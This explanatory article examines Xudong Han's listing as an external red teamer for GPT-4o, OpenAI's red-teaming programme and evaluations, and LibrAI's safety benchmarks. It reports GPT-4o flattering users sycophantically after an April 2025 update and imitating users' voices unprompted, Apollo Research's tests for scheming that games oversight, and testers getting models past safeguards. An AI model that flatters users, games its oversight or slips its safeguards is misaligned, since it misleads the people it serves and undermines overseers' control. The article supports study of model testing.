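# Xudong Han and the external red teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4o

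## Xudong Han and OpenAI's outside testers before GPT-4o (2022 to early 2024)

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists Xudong Han, an AI safety researcher and company founder, among the outside red teamers of GPT-4o. OpenAI does not say what Han tested, when, or for how long.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed GPT-4o to take in any mix of text, sound, images and video and to answer in text, sound or images. Red teaming is structured testing for harmful behaviour, flaws and weak safeguards in an AI system. An external red teamer is someone from outside the developer whom the developer engages to do this testing. Developers report a model's capabilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards in a document called a system card.

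The phrase "red team" comes from security work, where it means a group that plays the attacker against a plan or computer system. AI developers use it more loosely. OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card* that it was using the term for several kinds of testing, and said it wanted clearer terms to avoid giving false assurance. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a letter to the US standards agency, defines red teaming to include ordinary, well-meant requests that lead to harmful answers. Under that definition, someone who studies bias is as useful to a red team as someone who breaks into computers.

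### Han's research and the founding of LibrAI

Han studied bias before moving to AI safety. Han's online CV lists a master's degree in data science at the University of Melbourne, followed by doctoral study there from February 2020 to December 2023 on fairness in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Trevor Cohn and Tim Baldwin supervised the doctorate. Most of the papers on the CV are about one fault in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier often picks up a link in its training data between the right answer and a person's gender or ethnicity, and then works better for some groups than for others.

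*fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), written during Han's doctoral years, describes FairLib, an open-source toolkit that collects 14 methods of reducing bias in classifiers and compares them on the same terms. Han is third of the six authors on that version, but the CV lists Han first on the conference version, and the code is hosted under Han's own account, so Han's later claim to have led the project has some support.

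FairLib's main measure of bias is a gap between groups. For example, a model might read short biographies and guess each person's profession from a list of 28. For each profession, the true positive rate, $TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of people in that profession whom the model labels correctly. If the rate is the same for women and men, the model meets the standard of equal opportunity. Closing the gap usually lowers accuracy, and no method tends to be best on both. With accuracy held to at least 0.7 on the biography data, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues tried reached a fairness score of about 0.89 and another about 0.95. FairLib can rank methods by a single number, $\sqrt{(p^*-p)^2+(f^*-f)^2}$, which is the distance between a method's performance $p$ and fairness $f$ and the best achievable values of each. These measures require labelled data with a known right answer for every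 item, which people who test an open-ended chatbot mostly don't have.

Han's company, LibrAI, started in 2023. It had support from the business incubator at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, where Han also has a research post, according to MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025). The incubator gave LibrAI a grant in the company's first funding round, and Baldwin, by then the university's provost, advised Han, according to MBZUAI's *September startup spotlight* (2024). LibrAI had seven people in April 2024 and eight that September.

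Han explained the move from research to business in an interview for MBZUAI's *AI Startup Spotlight Series* (2024). Two cases had served as "wake-up calls". One was an automated hiring tool at Amazon that discriminated against women. The other was COMPAS, software that American judges and parole officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and which turned out to be biased against certain groups. Both are fairness cases of the kind Han had studied. The release of ChatGPT then persuaded Han that discussion of safety and ethics was falling behind the technology, and that practical products would do more about it than further papers. (Han had by then also co-written Do-Not-Answer, a dataset of questions that a safe model should decline.)

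Han's concerns in that interview went beyond bias. Han said a system has to understand the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and keep working in settings that differ from the ones it learned in. Han's answer was "regulating AI with AI". Han argued that AI systems are already powerful but cannot make sense of human rules, so people need another AI system with comparable powers to teach and supervise them. LibrAI's product for this was called TrustLib. Han compared it to a mentor for young superheroes, an analogy that conveys the ambition but explains little about how the product works and leaves open who checks the supervisor. On its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, LibrAI promised automated safety services at 100 times the efficiency and a tenth of the cost of methods that rely heavily on people. The company gave no measurements there to support those figures,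 so they are best read as advertising.

### From DALL-E 2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's use of outside testers, by contrast, began with people typing prompts. In February 2022 the company invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that OpenAI followed one of their main suggestions, which was to limit the first release to trusted users. The preview opened in April, at first to about 400 people and only for non-commercial use. By 18 May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the company was preparing to admit up to 1,000 new users a week.

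Still, the order had changed since GPT-3, an earlier text model that scholars were probing for bias while commercial customers were already using it. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox the year before that "maybe" this "should change for future models". Agarwal later co-wrote the company's white paper on external red teaming.

The external testing of GPT-4 was much larger. OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 experts before the release in March 2023. They came mainly from fields such as fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They first tested early versions with few safeguards, then versions with mitigations, which are changes to a model or the product around it intended to reduce a risk.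 OpenAI said that their findings prompted safety research and further rounds of testing, but that many risks remained.

Testers' pay and hours are easier to establish for GPT-4 than for most such programmes because testers talked to the press. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times report, drew on interviews with more than a dozen of them. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed had earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 people, the exercise took roughly 500 to 2,000 hours and cost at most about $200,000 in fees.

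OpenAI had picked testers for their research or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The company acknowledged that this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values, and had favoured the dangers that academics and AI firms already worried about. According to Murgia's interviews, the testers were largely based in the United States and Europe, and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among them. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the GPT-4 red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing also had to go further.

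OpenAI continued to use outside testers through 2023. Its *GPTV System Card* records that outside experts tested GPT-4's ability to interpret images, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes similar work on the company's next image generator. OpenAI chose testers to suit each product. For GPT-4 it had prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL·E 3 it wanted people who knew about misleading images, bias and how pictures represent different groups.

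### The Red Teaming Network

Up to this point, OpenAI had mostly assembled testers separately for each major release. In September 2023 it opened applications for the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts it could call on for particular tests at any stage from early development through deployment. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

The call named 26 fields of interest, among them chemistry, psychology, child safety, finance, linguistics, and "Fairness and Bias". Han's research falls under the last of these, but that is not evidence that Han applied. OpenAI asked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for fluency in more than one language, varied backgrounds, and a geographic spread that would partly correct the Western tilt of the GPT-4 team. It did not require technical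 ability or experience with language models.

The call did not define its criterion on conflicts of interest, which is hard to apply because people who know enough to test an advanced model often work on AI themselves. In the white paper mentioned above, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. They describe this as a problem that still needs addressing.

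OpenAI said that membership of the Network might take as few as 5 to 10 hours a year. It said it would not contact every member about every project and would favour new perspectives from one round of testing to the next, so a member had not necessarily tested any given model. OpenAI would pay members for the projects they took part in. They would work under a non-disclosure agreement, and their involvement might stay confidential indefinitely, but they could still publish their other research. OpenAI also noted that it had published many red-teaming findings itself.

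These terms seem to have been usual for OpenAI's testers. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, a report based on interviews with four of them, says that OpenAI recruits and pays its red teamers, that some decline the money, and that most have to sign confidentiality agreements about the specifics of what they find. Han's MBZUAI interview, published on 24 April 2024 while outsiders were already testing GPT-4o, does not mention work for OpenAI. That omission would be expected if Han had signed such an agreement, but equally so if Han had not yet started or was not asked.

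### What external red teaming is for

The fullest account of OpenAI's reasons came after GPT-4o, in the white paper of November 2024. Ahmad and colleagues give external red teaming four purposes:

- **Discovery of novel risks.** Testers look for dangers that arise because a model can do something new, takes a new kind of input, or behaves differently from its predecessors.
- **Stress testing of mitigations.** Testers try to get past the safeguards. With DALL-E 2 they found a gap in the protections against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before release.
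- **Domain expertise.** Some answers can only be judged by a person who knows the subject, whether that is medicine, law or the politics of a region. Scientists, for instance, helped to assess how well OpenAI's later o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.
- **Independent assessment.** Outside experts contribute to the company's judgement of risk, which is supposed to make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

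The fourth purpose is the most open to challenge. Under the Network's terms, OpenAI chooses the testers, pays them and binds them to confidentiality. OpenAI also writes the system card. Testers can still think independently, but they have little freedom to publish a dissenting verdict. Leonard Tang, whose firm Haize Labs was also paid by OpenAI to red-team GPT-4o, told Sherwood News that models need a tester without any conflict of interest. OpenAI's own call for the Network described red teaming as a complement to third-party audits.

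Red teaming also has limits, however independent the testers. OpenAI wrote in its letter to the standards agency that red teaming alone cannot establish how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or provide enough information to judge how severe a harm would be. Expert testers cover many areas thinly. When a tester finds a bad answer, it shows that the model can give that answer, but someone still has to measure how often it does.

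OpenAI builds these evaluations from the testers' examples. Staff or models generate more cases of the same problem, experts label a reference set, and the company can then run the evaluation on later models quickly and cheaply. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 both to multiply the red teamers' examples and to check the results. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a post that accompanied the white paper, OpenAI said it was optimistic about using more powerful AI to find models' mistakes on a larger scale. Han had been selling a version of that idea since at least April, though OpenAI still wanted people to produce the initial examples.

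## The outside testing of GPT-4o and its place in the release (March to August 2024)

OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. In the system card, OpenAI reports working with more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The group was larger than the GPT-4 team and looks more international, but people with a background in a country may not live there, and OpenAI published no breakdown.

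The testers reported expertise in fields including chemistry, law, child safety, and fairness and bias. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks, and stress-test the mitigations as staff developed them, especially those for speech. Their testing covered areas including violent and sexual content, disinformation, bias, privacy, impersonation, copyright, science, and people's emotional responses to the model.

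The testers worked in four phases and used a series of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Sound, text | Sound, text |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early mitigations | Sound, images, text | Sound, text |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved mitigations | Sound, images, text | Sound, images, text |
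| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the ChatGPT iPhone app | Sound, video | Sound |

The phases had 170 places in total, so if about 100 people took part, many of them must have served in more than one phase.

Ahmad and colleagues write that testing an early model shows its underlying abilities while staff still have time to act, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. They add that testing a finished product shows what users will get but leaves less time to fix it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI put 130 of the 170 tester places in the last two phases, which used versions fairly close to release.

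### A launch in the middle of the testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, at first with text output only. Outside testing continued for several weeks after that. OpenAI did not date the individual phases, so it is unclear how many came before the launch.

The overlap is less alarming because the testers were concentrating on speech, and OpenAI had not yet released the new voice feature. By 8 August, when the company published the system card, it was describing Advanced Voice Mode as a "limited alpha", an early trial with restricted access. The card is also mostly about voice. On text and images, OpenAI said it had found no risks beyond those in its earlier cards for GPT-4 and its image-reading version. Still, the public had been using the text version for more than two months before the company published this account of its safety. External testing of the API, the interface through which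 other developers build on the model, was still going on.

The press reports of rushed testing before the May launch concern a different set of tests, OpenAI's own Preparedness evaluations for catastrophic risks. In a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal carried, three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry these evaluations. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company's leaders had already set a launch date, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers finished the evaluations in a week.

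A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed beforehand and planned to launch an earlier version it had already tested if the results were alarming. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

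The two sides agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. The Post's story was out by 12 July, when the Washington Examiner published *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). Nearly a month later, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had run these evaluations throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The week in the Post's story was probably that sweep.

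The preparedness team said it was still waiting for the final model a few weeks before the launch. Any external testers who worked on GPT-4o in March, and probably for much of April, must therefore have tested a different version from the one OpenAI released.

### The imitated voice

The best-documented result of the programme is that, on rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o replied in a voice like the user's own. The model can generate speech in a voice that it has heard only briefly, but OpenAI wanted it to use a few preset voices, which the company had created with actors. The web version of the card includes a recording in which the model bursts out with "No!" and carries on in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

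Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with the discovery. OpenAI has not said which tester made it, or in which phase. The company linked some cases to very short, often inaudible user messages, such as a cough or background noise in a car. Spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

A model that copies voices could help a fraudster impersonate someone, but here nobody had asked for an imitation, so it was not obvious what kind of problem this was. Ahmad and colleagues treat it partly as a user experience problem, because an assistant should keep the voice it has been given.

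OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that used only the approved voices. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

In the published tests, the classifier caught every voice change, both in English and in other languages, for a recall (true positive rate) of 1.0. Its precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 1 in 25 and 1 in 20 alarms were false, respectively. A false alarm cuts off a harmless conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was happening more than necessary outside English.

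The figure for other languages is an average across roughly the 20 most widely spoken, so it could hide poor results in some of them. OpenAI did find differences in the classifier's performance between languages, using the red teamers' multilingual recordings. The testers' data had also helped to expose the fault that the classifier was meant to remedy.

OpenAI called the remaining risk "minimal" based on internal tests, for which it gave no sample size. The perfect score covers only what the company counted as "meaningful deviations". The model could still slip into another voice, but OpenAI had added a way of stopping the conversation when it did.

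### From testers' recordings to repeatable tests

After a round of red teaming, OpenAI's staff separate the examples that break an existing policy from those that no policy covers. For the second group, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe, in which case the company decides. Staff can then build evaluations from the examples the company keeps and repeat them on later versions, as they did with DALL-E 3.

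OpenAI sometimes replayed a tester's example in many voices to see whether a safeguard still worked. It also converted its existing written tests into speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, and usually graded a transcript of the reply. In one set of fairness tests with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries, the model did not do significantly worse than it did with OpenAI's preset voices, and its refusals did not vary noticeably. These tests did not cover accents in other languages.

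Repeatable tests also let OpenAI compare an early version of GPT-4o with the one it deployed. The early version correctly refused to identify a person by voice in 83% of cases, and the deployed version did so in 98%. Correct responses to questions about a speaker's traits rose from 60% to 84%. For example, the model was supposed to decline to guess at someone's intelligence but give a cautious answer about an accent.

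Some of the published figures differ between versions of the card. In the main text of the PDF, OpenAI reports that 0.95 of text answers and 0.93 of spoken answers were not unsafe. In the web version and the PDF's appendix, it gives 0.99 and 1.0. OpenAI does not explain the difference in either version. Both pairs support its conclusion that the model's refusals carry over from text to speech, but 7% of spoken answers were unsafe according to the first pair, compared with almost none according to the second.

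The bigger weakness is that Voice Engine produces clean speech, so the repeatable tests were weakest in the conditions where people had noticed problems. OpenAI warned that its tests might not capture background noise, people talking over each other, or differences in intonation. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that poor sound quality and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable, and it had linked some of the voice imitations to noisy surroundings.

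### The Preparedness ratings and the outside assessments

The evaluations described so far mostly measured everyday safety. OpenAI judged severe risks separately under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, which at the time covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, and OpenAI could deploy the model only if that rating was medium or lower after mitigations.

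GPT-4o scored low in three categories and just reached medium for persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. OpenAI tested persuasion by comparing GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model's work was no more persuasive overall than the professionals' articles, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, which was enough for text to be rated medium.

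The persuasion risk rating for voice stayed at low. Red teamers had got GPT-4o to repeat false claims and conspiracy theories aloud, and they worried that speech would make them more convincing. OpenAI's study of more than 3,800 people in the United States is somewhat reassuring. Conversations with the voice model shifted people's political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human did, and its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. A week later, little of the effect remained. But the study measured party preferences, not whether people believe a conspiracy theory they hear in an emotional voice.

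OpenAI classified GPT-4o as medium risk because of its persuasion rating; its ratings in the other categories were all low. In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded persuasion within its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this "strikes me as a mistake", given how persuasive language models were becoming.

OpenAI's Preparedness evaluations measure risks that the company has already defined, and the results determine whether it may release the model. Red teamers mainly look for risks that nobody has defined. Their findings can influence a release, but the system card contains no rule under which those findings would stop one.

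Two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, carried out third-party assessments of GPT-4o and reported their own findings. METR tested how well the model could complete long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity without human help. In the PDF, OpenAI gives the number of tasks as 86 and says METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. In the web version, OpenAI gives the number as 77 and omits that finding. METR also published a full report on its methods and results, while the individual red teamers had no comparable way to publish theirs.

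Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for the abilities needed for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its oversight mechanisms to achieve a goal. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe, but weak on tasks that required it to act on such reasoning. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Its researchers used basic set-ups and put only modest effort into drawing out the model's full abilities, so the results do not establish an upper limit on what it could do.

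Both organisations did this work after the text launch in May, so it could inform OpenAI's decisions about voice and later releases but could not have influenced the decision to launch GPT-4o. OpenAI blurred the distinction slightly by thanking METR and Apollo in the card as "red teaming organizations".

### How much can red teaming establish?

Michael Feffer and colleagues raised doubts about red teaming in the title of their 2024 paper, *Red-teaming for generative AI: Silver bullet or security theater?* Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Ahmad and colleagues cite the paper where they concede that red teaming alone is "not a panacea", and they thank Feffer among the people who advised them.

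The imitated voice is good evidence that the testing of GPT-4o was not just for show, because OpenAI learned of a fault it might otherwise have missed and changed the product. Outsiders cannot tell how typical that was. OpenAI described the problems in the card as illustrative, and did not publish how many the testers reported, how many it fixed, or how many it chose to leave unfixed. The card could have looked much the same whether OpenAI fixed most of what the testers found or only a few convenient examples.

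In OpenAI's own white paper, Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs to go together with thresholds set by people outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers discover. The GPT-4o programme had no such thresholds, and OpenAI's own staff decided which findings mattered.

Other limits would remain even with a fully independent referee. This kind of testing takes more time and money than many smaller developers have. Testers have to think like attackers and spend time with disturbing material, which can harm them psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. Publishing a new weakness may help people exploit it, which is a good reason for some secrecy, but secrecy also makes the programme harder to check. And as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level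 answer is dangerous.

### GPT-4o after the tests

Red teaming findings also go out of date as a model changes. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name after 2024, and one update in April 2025 went badly wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed what happened from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In a trial, users preferred one of these and were more likely to return to it daily.

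The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version "felt off". It flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and users immediately complained that the chatbot was absurdly sycophantic. Two days later the company decided to return to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. Staff traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked.

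The people who tested GPT-4o in 2024 could not have assessed a version that did not yet exist. Repeating the old evaluations on that version would not have been enough, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in place, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Employees noticed the problem by talking to the model and judging its answers, much as red teamers do, but the company gave more weight to usage figures than to their judgment.

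The 2024 testers had noticed something related. Given early access to the voice feature, they thanked the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. In the system card, OpenAI called such remarks apparently benign but said they needed further study. It then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

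OpenAI moved towards automated testing partly because a model that keeps changing needs tests that can be repeated just as often. In November 2024, when it published the white paper, OpenAI also released research on getting AI systems to produce a wider variety of test cases. In July 2026 it announced an automated red-teaming model in *GPT-Red* (2026), saying that human testing alone was hard to scale. It planned to use the model alongside human and third-party testers.

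GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and some users who found GPT-5 colder regretted the change. By July 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6.

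## What the credit to Xudong Han establishes (August 2024 onwards)

Han's credit is on the last page of the GPT-4o system card before the references. The name is third from last in a list headed "Red Teamers", which is roughly alphabetical by first name. The list has 97 names, but OpenAI puts the number of testers at more than 100 and does not explain the difference. Some testers may have preferred to stay anonymous (one appears only as "Alexa W"), or the larger figure may include people from the three organisations that OpenAI thanks separately (METR, Apollo Research and the AI security company Virtue AI).

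Above the names, OpenAI thanks its testers for helping "at early stages of development" and for informing its risk assessments and the system card. It adds that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies".

This disclaimer mainly protects the testers. OpenAI would have listed someone who wanted the voice feature delayed in the same way as someone who thought it was ready, so Han's name on the list doesn't show that he supported the release. Thanking the testers also didn't mean that OpenAI endorsed their other work, including LibrAI's products.

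OpenAI gives no employer, field, phase, hours or findings for any of the 97, but it credits its own staff by role. For example, it lists Troy Peterson as red-teaming lead and Saachi Jain as audio safety lead. It describes some of the red teamers' findings without naming who made them. One tester reported that GPT-4o could understand research-level quantum physics, which would make it "a more intelligent brainstorming partner". Others heard it speak languages other than English with a non-native accent. Readers cannot match these findings to people on the list, so they cannot tell whether Han found an important fault or none.

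The phrase "early stages" does not help to date Han's work either, because the thanks also cover the people who tested the final candidates. The first two phases, though, had only 40 places between them, so at least 57 of the 97 people on the list can't have taken part in either. If Han was typical, Han probably saw only the later versions. But OpenAI chose testers for their expertise and may have wanted Han's early on.

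How much work Han did is just as uncertain. Sherwood News quoted an anonymous GPT-4o tester who was asked to test five or six versions over three months, with specific functions to try each time. Han may have done as much, or may have spent a few hours on a single version.

### Which Xudong Han?

In its list, OpenAI does not specify which Xudong Han it credits, and several researchers share the name. The online bibliography *Xudong Han* almost certainly combines the work of several people. It lists at least 45 papers, published between 2007 and 2024, under one author. They include work on fairness in language processing, the field of LibrAI's Han, as well as papers on a lobster-inspired robotic finger, software for choosing cancer drugs, and landslide risk along the Jinsha River in China.

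One of the others might have looked like a suitable tester. A 2007 paper on the page comes from a conference on information hiding. That subject is close to steganography (concealing messages inside other material), which OpenAI's testers reported among their fields of expertise. The tester could also be a Xudong Han who has never published a paper.

Still, LibrAI's Han is the best candidate, because it would be surprising if another Xudong Han matched the job so closely. Han researches fairness and bias, one of the testers' fields. In November 2024, Han's GitHub profile displayed four LibrAI projects: FairLib, Do-Not-Answer, a fact-checking tool called Loki, and a collection of papers about red teaming language models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. GPT-4o was multimodal, and its testers also looked at disinformation.

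Confirmation from Han or LibrAI is missing. Han's homepage and GitHub profile do not mention testing for OpenAI, and neither does the April 2024 interview with MBZUAI. The *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) of Haonan Li, LibrAI's chief technology officer, lists an early investment in the company from MiraclePlus, a start-up accelerator, but no work for OpenAI.

Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for Han's silence after August 2024, because OpenAI had by then published the name and some other testers on the list have since described their involvement openly. The founder of a young AI safety company would also have a good commercial reason to do so. The silence is therefore weak evidence against the identification, because Han's homepage is only a few sentences long, Li had no particular reason to list a colleague's outside work, and Han may have been cautious about the agreement.

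The tester is probably LibrAI's Han, then, but the evidence is circumstantial. It consists of a shared name and a close match of expertise.

### How OpenAI may have recruited Han

A footnote in the system card gives a clue to how OpenAI found its testers. It lists 26 fields of expertise, from cognitive science to languages and linguistics, that OpenAI had listed in the same order in its call for applications to the Red Teaming Network. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the list includes a field as unusual as steganography. OpenAI describes the fields as "self-reported", so the testers probably picked them from the Network's application form or from a list copied from it.

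At least one person on the GPT-4o list did work through the Network. By Deng's own account, the security researcher Gelei Deng was an independent contractor there and helped evaluate DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Operator, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf.

That makes it fairly likely that Han was a member too. But OpenAI could have given the same form to people it recruited in other ways, including testers it knew from earlier models. It has not published a list of the Network's members. Proof of membership would show how OpenAI found Han and on roughly what terms Han worked, but not what Han tested.

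### A personal credit

OpenAI listed Han as an individual and did not include LibrAI among the organisations it thanked. The simplest reading is that Han tested GPT-4o in a personal capacity.

OpenAI's list of organisations is incomplete. The card's acknowledgements omit Haize Labs, which OpenAI paid to red-team GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Leonard Tang. LibrAI's absence therefore does not rule out that the company took part, though there is no evidence that it did.

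A personal credit can also become a company's credit later. Torin van den Bulk is listed three places above Han, also without an employer. In *OpenAI*, a case study on its website, the security company ControlPlane identifies van den Bulk as one of its own people and links the work to the Red Teaming Network. It reports that van den Bulk tested GPT-4o and three later products: Operator, the o3-mini model, and Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. By the end of the case study, the company calls all this "ControlPlane's participation".

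The case study establishes which Torin van den Bulk OpenAI meant and gives the general areas of the work, including privacy, impersonation and the misuse of tools. It gives much less detail about what van den Bulk found. Most of ControlPlane's figures for GPT-4o come straight from OpenAI's system card and describe the model's performance after the work of more than 100 testers and OpenAI's own staff.

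ControlPlane also writes that the findings fed directly into OpenAI's launch decisions. OpenAI said only that testers had informed its risk assessments, and it launched the text version before they had finished. ControlPlane was advertising its security services on the same page, so it had reason to emphasize the connection. A similar page from LibrAI would remove the doubt about Han's identity but might add little about Han's results.

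### The o1 list

OpenAI did not credit Han as a tester for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The o1 system card (2024), which OpenAI updated on 5 December 2024, includes the results of external red teaming on a near-final checkpoint.

Han's absence is not evidence of poor work on GPT-4o or a falling-out with OpenAI. GPT-4o's main novelty was speech and o1's was reasoning, so OpenAI had reason to look for different people. The published accounts of Deng's and van den Bulk's work don't mention o1 either, yet both went on to test Operator.

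### A tester with a company to run

If the tester was LibrAI's Han, OpenAI gave early access to someone selling AI safety services. Han told MBZUAI in April 2024 that customers could already use LibrAI's products through a web app and would soon be able to build its services into their own systems through an API.

Han also named an AI company called Moonshot as one of LibrAI's partners. This was presumably Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi chatbot and a competitor of OpenAI. Han gave no details of the partnership, which may have been minor, but a developer would still want to know about such a connection before showing someone an unreleased model.

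Ahmad and colleagues call the wider problem "picking early winners". An evaluation company with early access could prepare tests for the new model before its rivals had seen it, or learn how a leading developer organises its own testing. This head start may be a large advantage in a young industry. Han told MBZUAI that success in AI safety depended on having the most skilled team and "the swiftest business strategies".

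OpenAI has sent mixed signals about such advantages. In its call for the Network, it asked for people with no conflicts of interest. But in its instructions to GPT-4 testers, it had encouraged them to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products", according to an email that one of them, Nathan Labenz, shared and Sherwood News quoted. That comes close to inviting the head start that Ahmad and colleagues later warned about. Whether the GPT-4o testers received similar encouragement is unknown.

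Read strictly, the Network's criterion would have excluded both the head of LibrAI and van den Bulk, whose employer sells AI security services, so OpenAI evidently did not apply it that strictly. There is a reasonable case for leniency, because even an outsider who runs a company has a smaller stake in a smooth launch than the developer's own staff. But leniency works better with disclosure, and OpenAI has not published what interests its testers declared or how it handled them.

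Han's possible advantage was limited. Testers had a lead of only about two months on the text version of GPT-4o and a longer lead on speech, but LibrAI's public projects dealt mainly with text. Nothing in the public record shows that Han or LibrAI used inside knowledge of GPT-4o or gained any business from the access.

Work for OpenAI by its chief executive could also give LibrAI a conflict of interest, because the company later launched a public leaderboard that scores models. MBZUAI reported in 2025 that the scores are partly based on users' choices between two anonymous answers. A company that ranks models ought to say whether its chief executive has done paid work, even briefly, for one of their developers. It is unknown whether Han accepted any payment. A one-sentence disclosure from LibrAI would resolve most of this concern and establish whether its founder is the Xudong Han on OpenAI's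 list.

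## LibrAI's evaluation work and its relation to red teaming (2023 to 2026)

Han's published work on testing models is easier to assess than the credit from OpenAI, because LibrAI has released questions, methods and scores. Much of this work concerns safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions and scoring rules for comparing the safety of models.

### Do-Not-Answer

In August 2023, seven months before outsiders began testing GPT-4o, *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented 939 requests that a responsible model should decline or challenge. Han is one of its three joint first authors. AI companies had similar collections but kept them largely private, and the team wanted a free one for developers of open models, which often had weak safeguards.

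The researchers divided the requests into five areas of risk, 12 types of harm and about 60 specific risks. The largest areas are information hazards, such as leaking private data (248 requests), and malicious uses (243). The others are discrimination and toxic content (176), misinformation (155), and harms from the way people relate to chatbots (117). The last includes emotional dependence, a concern that came up again in the testing of GPT-4o.

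GPT-4 drafted the requests from the list of risks, and the team rewrote or removed those that had harmless answers. They then gave six models the full set. Three people independently labelled each of the 5,634 answers, recording whether it was harmful and whether the model had refused, rebutted the premise, discussed both sides, given cautious advice, said it didn't know or couldn't help, or complied. They discussed disagreements until they settled on a label.

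Usually, only answers that complied with the request were harmful, but some answers from the weaker models began with a refusal and then gave harmful advice. An answer could also comply without doing harm, as when a model only agreed to help interpret a blood test.

| Model | Harmful answers (of 939) | Harmless according to people | Harmless according to GPT-4 | Harmless according to Longformer |
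|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 3 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Claude | 16 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 97.6% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Vicuna | 52 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| ChatGLM2 | 85 | 90.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

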